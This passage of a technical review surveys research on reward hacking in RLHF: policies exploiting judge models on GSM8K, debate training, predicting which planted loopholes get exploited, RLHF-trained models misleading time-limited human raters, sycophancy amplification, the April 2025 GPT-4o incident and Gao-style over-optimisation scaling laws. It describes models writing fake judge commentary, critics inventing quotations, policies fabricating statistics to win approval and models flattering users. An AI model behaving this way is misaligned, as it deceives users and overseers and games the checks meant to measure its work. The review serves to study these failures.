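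### Judges tested against known answers

Mathematics problems with known answers avoid this difficulty, because the rest of the response doesn't affect whether the final answer matches the correct one. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Each judge saw the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the final answer was right. The judges stayed fixed during training, which included no KL penalty.

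With the 3B Qwen2.5 model as judge, the share of the 0.5B policy's held-out answers that the judge accepted rose from 0.57 to 0.91 over 150 steps, while the share that were correct fell from 0.33 to 0.25. The table gives the results for all seven judges that Wang paired with this policy.

| Judge | AUC before training | Answers accepted, step 0 → 150 | Answers correct, step 0 → 150 | Depth of exploitation |
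|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.33 → 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.60 → 0.88 | 0.33 → 0.30 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 0.59 → 0.94 | 0.33 → 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 0.60 → 0.91 | 0.33 → 0.11 | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.09 | 0.98 |

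AUC ("area under the curve") is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. AUC resembles pairwise accuracy, except that the two answers may belong to different problems. Wang measured it on the policy's own answers before training.

Depth of exploitation compares the judge's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, before and late in training:

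depth = (late rate − initial rate) / (1 − initial rate).

A depth of 0 means no change, and a depth of 1 means the judge ends up accepting every wrong answer. For each pairing, Wang set the acceptance threshold so that the judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers. At that threshold, the 3B judge accepted 27% of the 0.5B policy's wrong answers before training and 86% during steps 101 to 150.

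Gao and colleagues found that true reward first rises and then falls, but Wang found no clear initial rise. Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, average held-out accuracy never gained more than 0.04 during training.

To test whether the judges caused the poor results, Wang repeated the training with correctness itself as the reward. The 1.5B policy gained 0.054 in accuracy (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096), so its earlier lack of improvement was due to the judges. The 0.5B policy showed no detectable gain (0.022, 95% interval −0.015 to 0.059), so its failure to improve under a judge is not evidence against that judge. Its large losses do count against the judges, because its accuracy ended at 0.32 under the correct reward, compared with 0.02 and 0.09 under the judges.

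Accuracy on the training samples rose in 11 of the 12 pairings. Those samples include random variation, whereas the held-out test used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token. After 50 steps under the 3B judge, the 1.5B policy's accuracy had risen by 0.23 on random samples but by only 0.035 under greedy decoding, which Wang could not distinguish from zero. The policy was mostly giving its most likely answers more consistently. This also happened early in the runs with the correct reward, so it isn't a sign of exploitation, but it can hide exploitation from someone who tracks only the training samples.

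Most of the wrong answers the judge accepted were ordinary mistakes in fluent prose. In one, the 1.5B policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted it. In a sample of 220 accepted answers, 127 set the problem up wrongly, 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 misread a quantity. None of these solutions contained text addressed to the judge, unlike the outputs Liu and colleagues found.

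Judges with higher AUC were exploited less. Over the 12 pairings, the rank correlation between AUC and depth was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Wang acknowledges that this interval is too narrow, because it treats the pairings as independent when many share a judge or a policy. Size alone didn't explain the differences, since judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters ranged in depth from 0.37 to 0.85 depending on family. Each pairing had only two to four runs, no policy had more than 1.5 billion parameters, and the judges answered with a single word and no reasoning. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Wang discloses that Claude Opus 5.5 ran the computations and wrote the manuscript under his direction.

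### Does the judge's ability or its gap to the policy set the pace?

A developer who trains increasingly strong policies needs to know whether a judge that resists exploitation by one policy will also resist it by the next. It should do so about as well if exploitation depends only on the judge's own ability, but if exploitation depends on how the judge compares with the policy, the same judge becomes less reliable with every improvement in the policy.

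Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, take the second view, writing that exploitation "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". At Google DeepMind, they trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the validation problems itself. The policy's accuracy started slightly below that level, soon passed it, and peaked at 72.6%. It then declined while the scores the judge gave the policy kept rising. When they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words, exploitation came faster.

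That comparison kept the policy the same, so weakening the judge both lowered its ability and widened the gap, and the result fits either explanation. Wang tried to separate the explanations by comparing pairings for which they imply different results. He measured the judge's lead over the policy as the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's initial accuracy. The 3B judge had a lead of 2.40 over the 0.5B policy, and the 7B judge had a lead of 1.49 over the 1.5B policy. If the lead determined how quickly exploitation developed, it should have developed no faster under the 3B judge. Instead, exploitation reached a depth of 0.5 after about 26 steps under the 3B judge and about 90 under the 7B judge. In a second comparison, also planned in advance, exploitation was again faster in the pairing where the judge had the larger lead, taking 19 steps compared with 37 in the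 other.

These comparisons favour the judge's own ability over its lead as the explanation, but don't settle the matter. Across all 12 pairings, the time to reach a depth of 0.3 had a rank correlation of 0.51 with AUC and 0.15 with the judge's lead, and Wang could not formally separate the two. Nearly all of his judges were at least as large as the policy, while Kenton and colleagues' claim concerns weaker judges. The 1.5B policy took at least as long to exploit the one smaller judge, Qwen3 0.6B, as it took to exploit a 1.5B judge. But Qwen3 0.6B solved the problems about as well as the policy and came from a different model family, so it hardly tests what happens when a policy is far more capable than its judge.

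Changing only the policy tests the gap more directly, and Wang's data on this are mixed. Against the 7B judge, the larger policy reached a depth of 0.5 about twice as fast as the smaller one. At a depth of 0.3 the difference almost disappeared, and against the 3B judge the larger policy was slower. In all three studies, a better judge of the same kind delayed exploitation. It is still unknown whether a much stronger policy would exploit that judge sooner.

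### Adding a critic to help the judge

In their main experiment, Kenton and colleagues left the judge unchanged but also gave it a critique of each solution. In this debate training, the policy acts under different prompts as a generator, which writes a solution, and as a critic, which argues that the solution is wrong. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the generator's final answer is correct. If the generator wins a share r of the votes, the critic's reward is 1 − r. The policy learns from both roles.

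Debate raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy then stayed near its peak instead of declining. Kenton and colleagues consider this more important than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. The judge's verdicts also tracked correctness for much longer than without a critic.

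The policy trained without a critic drifted toward the kind of output that Liu and colleagues saw. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of its responses contained commentary written as if by the judge or the critic. The judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Under debate, the generator didn't start writing such commentary, though it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

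The critic can exploit the judge too. In early experiments without a length limit, it wrote ever longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues controlled this with limits of 50 to 150 words, which also prevented the critic from explaining subtle errors fully. They think exploitation of the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training without such restrictions. They report that in a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues, accuracy rose under debate while the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections.

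Instructions did little to restrain the critic. One version of its prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, but its reward came only from votes against the generator, and by the end of training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. When the judge was weakened, the critic invented quotations and bluffed. Giving the generator a rebuttal partly made up for the weaker judge, bringing accuracy close to what the standard judge achieved with one critique.

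Exploitation was faster when the judge compared two solutions instead of grading one, which matters because preference training usually relies on comparisons. Debate needed more training steps, partly because only half of each batch improved the generator. Kenton and colleagues tested debate only on mathematics, and they warn that distinguishing a persuasive argument from a sound one may be much harder for a judge when answers can't be verified.

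### Predicting which flaws a policy will find

A developer may know that a judge accepts several kinds of flawed response without knowing which of them training will reinforce. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predicted this by measuring, before training, how often the starting policy produces each flaw and how often the judge accepts it. They call the product of these two rates *exposure*. Multiplying exposure by the number of responses per training step gives the expected number of times the flaw is rewarded in each step. With 256 responses per step, a flaw that appears in 4% of responses and is accepted 60% of the time is rewarded about six times. A flaw that appears in 0.3% of responses is rewarded less than once per step on average, even if the judge accepts it 90% of the time.

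Lyu and colleagues tested 14 kinds of degenerate response that contain no real attempt at a solution. Unlike Wang's judges, theirs compared the response with the correct answer, yet several still accepted many of these non-answers. The policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5B parameters, produced only 19 of them in 174,760 responses on its own, so the researchers added examples to its fine-tuning data. Each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and these shares were rotated between runs. This let the researchers change how often the policy produced a given kind without changing how readily the judge accepted it.

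The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The flaw that the judge accepted most often came first in only six, and the one that the policy produced most often in only two. Lyu and colleagues then recorded predictions before ten further runs. In four of these they blocked one flaw by rule, and the predictions based on exposure were right about the next flaw in three. In the other six they used just two flaws per run, chosen so that exposure ranked them differently from one of its two components. The predictions based on exposure were right in all six about which flaw the policy would exploit first and the period in which exploitation would begin.

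The policy also needed enough exposure to a flaw before it learned to exploit it. In the main runs, it collected between 234 and 804 rewards for a flaw before exploitation began, and it never learned to exploit a flaw that started with fewer than 1.92 expected rewards per step. The time to exploitation was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. The original policy produced responses with these flaws so rarely that even a judge that accepted all of them would have given fewer than 0.03 rewards per step, and exploitation never began in three runs without added examples.

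Exposure predicts only which flaw takes over first. In several runs a second flaw took over later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. GRPO compares each response with others to the same prompt. Early in training, most of those others are ordinary attempts, many of which the judge rejects. Once most responses in the group have the first flaw, another kind of response can spread only if the judge accepts it even more reliably.

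The same comparison explains why exploitation occurred only on hard problems. If the judge accepts a share q of the responses in a group of eight, GRPO gives each accepted response a weight of √(7(1 − q)/(8q)). The weight is about 1.9 on hard problems, where the judges initially accepted about 20% of responses, and about 0.7 on easy ones, where they accepted about 64%. A flawed response that passes therefore changes the policy more when honest attempts usually fail. Lyu and colleagues note that their hard and easy problems also came from different sources, which may account for part of the difference.

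All of this evidence comes from one small policy and from flaws that the researchers planted. Measuring exposure also requires a list of flaws to look for. The fluent wrong solutions in Wang's experiments would be hard to put on such a list, and the strategy that exploited Liu and colleagues' gold oracle took hold only after hundreds of training steps.

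## Do human labels escape the problem?

Developers could avoid reward models and judge models by asking people to label every pair of responses. Writing r_human for the score that a rater's verdicts imply, the proxy's error splits as it did with a gold oracle:

r̂ − r* = (r̂ − r_human) + (r_human − r*).

Direct human labels remove the first part, but the second remains because raters have limited time and may lack the knowledge to check what they read. The covariance identity holds for any source of scores, so a policy trained on human labels will drift toward whatever people overrate.

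### Raters with three minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether preference training makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. In the first task, the policy chose between two answers to a reading-comprehension question from QuALITY, whose passages average 5,000 tokens, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people hired through Upwork had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a coding problem from APPS, and could run their own tests. The true reward came from readers without a time limit in the first task, and from an average of 34 tests per problem in the second.

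People judged the policies before and after training but did not label responses during it. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues ran PPO separately against two reward models. The task-specific model was fitted to human verdicts on similar arguments, and the general one was fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For programming, the policy received a reward when its program passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the raters in a pilot study, who wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program.

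| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Raters' error rate | Raters' false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The false-positive rates cover only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. With the task-specific reward model, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs than on the original's, so they weren't making less effort.

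The trained policy invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, for its wrong answers and contradicted itself less. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test a rater wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness itself, correctness improved and the false-positive rate rose much less, which suggests that the flawed rewards were the cause.

### How much of the result survives

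Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the code for the reading task (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The training program cut each passage so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered from the remaining text. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but no passage. Neither the policy nor the reward model usually had enough information to identify the right answer, so training could improve little besides persuasiveness.

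Chandna and colleagues reran the general-reward version with a newer model, Llama 3.1, gave both models the full passage, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the missing text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the proxy reward rose. They attribute the original decline entirely to the missing text, which this last run contradicts. The missing text explains why the policy learned so little, but the change of model or of prompting must also have affected the decline.

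Wen and colleagues replied in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that many developers truncate text because they lack computing power. Wen's team had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. But the raters in their study had the passage, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood for.

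Nobody has repeated the human part of the study with the corrected training. The raters' errors were real, and they show that optimising a flawed proxy can produce answers that also fool people, but not how often ordinary preference training does this. The programming result is better supported. The code also cut about a third of the programming problems short, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They also accept the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

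### How a slight preference in the labels grows

Raters can also favour a feature of responses, such as length or agreement, without missing any particular error. According to Wen and colleagues, Singhal and colleagues (2023) trained a policy on a reward model fitted to upvotes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and the policy wrote long responses of lower quality. Sharma and colleagues (2023) studied *sycophancy*, the tendency to affirm what a user believes even when it is false. In existing preference data, they found that raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views, after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

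Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how such a preference grows in training. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let p be the share of the base policy's responses that agree with it. At the optimum of the KL-regularised objective, the share changes by

p(1 − p)(m_agree − m_correct) / E_base[exp(r̂/β)],

where m_agree and m_correct are the averages of exp(r̂/β) over the agreeing and the correcting responses. Agreement becomes more common exactly when m_agree is larger.

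Suppose raters choose a response that agrees with a false belief over one that corrects it 60% of the time, whichever two such responses they compare. The Bradley-Terry model turns this into a score gap of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points, and training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^(1/β), where β is the KL weight. If the base policy agrees with the false belief 20% of the time, the trained policy agrees 27% of the time at β = 1, 36% at β = 0.5 and 94% at β = 0.1. At a low KL weight, training therefore turns a mild preference in the labels into near-certain agreement, which no rater wanted.

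Training can also amplify a small preference for longer answers. Suppose raters pick an answer that is 100 words longer 55% of the time, so each extra word adds about 0.002 points to the reward. If the base policy's answers average 200 words with a standard deviation of 80, and lengths are roughly normally distributed, training at β = 0.1 raises the average to about 328 words. Halving β to 0.05 would add another 128 words.

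With a large β, the direction of the change depends on the average log-odds that raters choose agreement over correction, so a majority for agreement in most pairs does not guarantee a change toward agreement. If raters chose the agreeing response 55% of the time in nine of ten pairs, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, where the falsehood was glaring, the average would favour correction. With a small β, a few agreeing responses with very high scores can reverse that result.

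Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with a user's mistaken belief. They added such beliefs to factual questions, instructed a model to generate 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored the responses with the reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Best-of-N selection then increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, which was nearly guaranteed mathematically because the researchers used reward-model scores both to sort the prompts and to select the responses. The 30–40% figure is more informative, although a policy's own responses may score differently from those a model was instructed to write.

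Some of the bias may also arise during reward model training. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on preference data after randomly swapping a share of the labels. The correlation between a response's score and its length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 when half were swapped, which leaves no information about preferences in the labels. A reward model can thus favour length more strongly when its labels contain less information about preferences.

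Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, because a rater who shares the user's misconception will tend to prefer the response that repeats it. They didn't test this. Feedback buttons in a chat product collect labels from the person who wrote the prompt.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

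OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) describes several revisions in the update that were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal in reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses.

Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed datasets. Users also seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give the new version to a small number of users and compare the results. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B tests were a weak check on the new reward signal because they relied on much the same evidence: thumbs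 ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model that had learned to please users in the moment would do well on both the reward signal and the tests.

OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the revisions, which had each looked beneficial alone, may have made the model too sycophantic when combined. It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable responses. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. An earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was more definite and attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account describes a training run without the thumbs signal, so the size of that signal's contribution remains unknown. The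 episode is consistent with the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues derive, but the evidence doesn't separate that mechanism from other possible causes.

### Quick choices and considered judgements

One could object that a rater's choice isn't an error. If people choose the agreeable answer, then they prefer agreeable answers, and a policy that supplies them is aligned with human preferences.

This objection fails for Wen and colleagues' reading task by the raters' own standard. The raters were trying to find the right answer, and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one. When they accepted a wrong answer because of an invented statistic, they didn't get what they wanted. The objection is stronger when the choice doesn't depend on facts. Someone who prefers a warmer tone or a longer explanation isn't mistaken, and a developer would need a reason to override that preference.

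Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the difference between a quick choice and a judgement made after processing all the relevant information. Let Δ be the difference in reward that the rater would see after such a judgement. The log-odds of the actual choice are then

η + aΔ,

where a measures how much attention the comparison receives and η collects influences such as the order of the responses or a liking for a familiar format. A 50–50 split can mean that two responses are equally good (Δ is near 0), or that one is much better but the difference is hard to notice (a is near 0). A Bradley-Terry reward model treats both as a tie. The second case matters more for safety, since it includes fluent answers with a hidden flaw.

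More labels help only if the raters pay some attention to what matters. In Xing's model, the number of labels needed to tell which response is better grows in proportion to 1/(a²Δ²), so halving the attention quadruples that number, and with no attention no number is enough. Uneven attention can produce a wrong ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C. Raters choose A over each of the others 55% of the time. They choose B over C 75% of the time, because B and C use the same method and the mistake in C stands out beside B. If raters label each pair equally often, a Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their total win rate. B has 0.45 + 0.75 = 1.20 and A has 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10, so the reward model puts B first.

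Asking raters to explain their choices doesn't ensure that they have thought them through. Wu had 50 people choose the better of two AI responses, then on some trials showed them the rejected response as if they had chosen it and asked them to justify the choice. They failed to notice the swap in 91% of 200 trials, and some praised details that appeared only in the response they had rejected. They could no longer see the two responses side by side by then, so part of this is ordinary forgetting. The result doesn't prove that their original choices were wrong, but it does show that people can fluently defend a choice they didn't make. A written reason is therefore poor evidence that a rater had what a considered judgement needs, such as time to read the passage or run the program.

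### Disagreement between people

Raters may also disagree because they want different things. Liu, Shi and Sun give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. Asked who the president of South Africa was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check recent sources. A rater who preferred the first answer because they thought it was correct would have made an error, but two raters could disagree about whether the advice was useful or tiresome without either being wrong.

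More time and better information should reduce errors but won't remove honest disagreement, and we can't tell the two apart from a single set of labels. In Wu's study, participants agreed with the existing labels in a public preference dataset only 56.1% of the time, which could reflect carelessness, close calls or different tastes. Votes in Chatbot Arena are ambiguous in the same way. If a single score per model explained them, the log-odds of A beating B and of B beating C would add up to the log-odds of A beating C. Xing found that the votes break this rule by more than chance would explain. Uneven attention could be the cause, since it breaks the rule in the example of A, B and C above, but so could a mix of voters who each have their own consistent scores for the models.

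Standard training treats disagreement the same way it treats bias. Suppose 60% of people want a brief answer and 40% want a detailed one, and they all know which they want. The Bradley-Terry model again gives the brief answer a lead of 0.41 points. If the base policy produces each kind half the time, training at β = 0.1 makes 98% of the answers brief, so the 40% who want detail almost never get it.

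## How much true improvement can an oracle support before quality falls?

Even faulty labels usually contain some information about quality, so training often improves a policy before starting to harm it. In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how much a policy gains before that point, and most later experiments on over-optimisation, including those with judge models described above, use their design.

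### The rise and fall of the gold score

Gao and colleagues took their prompts and training recipe from InstructGPT and used a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters as the policy. The gold oracle labelled 100,000 pairs of the policy's responses, always preferring the response with the higher gold score. The researchers set aside 10,000 of these comparisons for testing the proxies, which left 90,000 for training. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimised against each proxy, using either best-of-N or PPO, and tracked the gold score as the policy moved away from the base policy.

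They measured that movement by d = √KL and found that two simple curves fitted the gold scores well:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

R is the gain over the base policy, in standard deviations of the gold score. The constants a and b (α and β in the paper, where β isn't the KL weight) depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how soon the improvement stops.

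Gao and colleagues chose these forms by trial and error, and the reinforcement learning form can't be right for very small movements, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite. But they chose the best-of-N form using data up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then successfully predicted the gold scores up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

The table traces a best-of-N curve with a = 1 and b = 0.25, round numbers chosen for illustration.

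| N | KL (nats) | d | Gain from a·d | Loss from b·d² | Net gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 2.43 | 1.48 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 2.50 | 0.66 |

The first ten samples achieve 83% of the maximum gain. The gain peaks at N = 148 and has fallen by a third by N = 60,000. In general, the peak is at d = a/2b and has a height of a²/4b. (A caption in the paper wrongly gives a/2b as the maximum score.) Halving b doubles the height of the peak and quadruples the divergence at which it occurs. For reinforcement learning, the curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), with a height of b·d. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the maximum gain is 0.90, at a divergence of 20 nats.

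These smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and the curves for single prompts are much messier. Gao and colleagues give the example of a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At N = 30,000, the selected answer was a definition of a pothole. Its gold score was 0.55, higher than the correct answer's, so the change from sponge to pothole counts as an improvement in this experiment.

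### Reward-model size, data and policy size

With larger reward models, a and b changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count, and the gold score peaked higher. In reinforcement learning, a hardly changed with size, so nearly all the benefit came from a smaller b. Gao and colleagues attribute b mostly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, so they interpret a smaller b as greater robustness to responses unlike the training data. They attribute the difference between a and the steeper slope of the proxy score to the regressional form.

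More data also raised the gold scores and reduced over-optimisation, but a and b followed no clean formula as the dataset grew. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size learned almost nothing. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss only from 0.693, the value for guessing, to 0.686. Four passes over the same comparisons reduced it to 0.684 and left the gold score unchanged, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons, which took the same number of steps, reduced it to 0.655. Larger reward models needed about as many comparisons as small ones to pass this threshold, though Gao and colleagues mention that other findings at OpenAI contradicted this.

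They also compared the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter one. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. This is some evidence against the idea that a stronger policy exploits a fixed oracle sooner, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

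### Divergence as a budget, and the KL penalty

PPO diverged much further from the base policy than best-of-N did for the same improvement, and also for the same loss of quality. Best-of-N stays close to the base policy, and its divergence grows only with log N. Under PPO without a penalty, each step starts from the previous policy, and divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. PPO had a wider gap between the two scores at first but eventually reached a higher gold score than best-of-N.

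They concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimisation across methods. A policy can increase its divergence by changing its wording in ways that affect neither reward, while a small, well-aimed change can transform the responses that matter and add little divergence. Within a single method, divergence still gave clean and repeatable curves.

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty did not change the gold score a policy reached at a given divergence. They varied the KL weight β from zero to large values, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. A larger β made training settle at a smaller divergence, which had the same effect on the gold score as stopping an unpenalised run early. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given divergence, so it widened the gap between proxy and gold.

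One possible reason is that the penalised runs came closer to the objective's exact solution, which by definition has the highest possible proxy reward at its divergence. In an online discussion of the paper, Gao and colleagues guessed instead that penalised runs need many more steps to reach the same divergence and that the extra steps "do something weird". They also said they were less confident in the finding itself than in their others, because it changed with the training settings. But it agrees with the later result of Liu and colleagues, whose policies over-optimised at every KL weight tested.

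### How the number of comparisons limits the gain

Gao and colleagues left open how the gain depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, answer this for a simplified model of training. Each possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes some responses suitable, and each response is suitable with probability p. The oracle labels M pairs of responses, and whoever chooses the pairs knows neither the rewards nor which prompts will come later. The base policy ignores the rewards, so its responses average μ. Training can use the labels in any way, provided that the trained policy's average KL divergence from the base policy is at most K. Then

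true gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit from K comes from a standard inequality. For any two distributions P and Q and any quantity f,

E_P[f] ≤ KL(P ‖ Q) + log E_Q[e^f].

Let P be the trained policy, Q the base policy and f = t(r* − μ), for some positive number t. Under the base policy r* is normally distributed, so the last term is t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

true gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

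This is true for every t, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The limit from M starts by counting. M pairs contain at most 2M different responses. The labels carry no information about any other response, so choosing one of those yields μ on average. Of the labelled responses, at most 2pM on average suit a given prompt. A policy can therefore do no better than return the best of these, or an unlabelled response if they are all below average. Let Z be the gain from doing so. Then e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t(r* − μ)) over the suitable labelled responses, and its average is at most (1 + 2pM)e^(t²σ²/2). Since t·E[Z] ≤ log E[e^(tZ)], by Jensen's inequality,

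E[Z] ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2.

This is the earlier expression with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so minimising over t again completes the proof. The argument would still hold if every label gave the exact rewards of both responses, so cleaner labels can help a policy approach the ceiling but can't raise it.

The ceiling rises very slowly with data. Suppose p = 0.001. With 300,000 comparisons, 1 + 2pM is 601 and its logarithm is 6.4, so the data bound is about 3.6σ. With 3 million comparisons it is about 4.2σ, so ten times as many comparisons raise the ceiling by 17%. Doubling the ceiling from 3.6σ would take about 65 trillion comparisons.

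Aouad and colleagues infer that the divergence budget should grow like log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the labels unused, and a larger one can't raise the ceiling. In the example, the two limits meet at 6.4 nats for 300,000 comparisons and at 8.7 nats for 3 million, about the divergence of best-of-N with N = 1,600 and N = 16,000. Developers can't adopt these figures directly, because p is a simplified stand-in for how well labels generalise across prompts, and nobody has measured it. If p were 0.0001, the limits for 300,000 comparisons would meet at 4.1 nats.

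### How close a policy can get to the ceiling

Aouad and colleagues also show that some policies come near the bound. They pick √(2M) responses and have the oracle compare every pair among them, which uses up the M comparisons and ranks the whole set. For each prompt, the policy draws about e^K of the suitable ranked responses at random and returns the highest-ranked. For large K and p√M, its gain is approximately

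σ√(2 · min{K, log(p√(2M))}).

Noisy labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model give the same result in the limit. The policy then ranks each response by the share of comparisons it won, and the errors average out as the set grows.

The square root inside the logarithm is the only important difference from the upper bound. For fixed p, the two bounds differ by a factor that approaches √2 as M grows, but slowly when p is small. The guarantee for finite datasets also requires p√(2M) to be at least 4, which at p = 0.001 means at least 8 million comparisons. With 300,000, the construction ranks only about 775 responses, and fewer than one of them suits a typical prompt. The theory therefore doesn't show that a policy can get near 3.6σ in that example.

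The theory also doesn't predict that quality will fall. The proxy in the proof is the expected true reward given the labels, so a policy's average proxy reward always equals its average true reward. Optimising the proxy therefore can't reduce true reward, which levels off in this model. Aouad and colleagues warn that too large a budget risks over-optimisation, but that risk comes from errors that a fitted reward model makes and their ideal proxy doesn't. In practice, quality often does fall. Rafailov and colleagues found this in 2024 even in methods like DPO that train no separate reward model.

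### A test with a larger gold oracle

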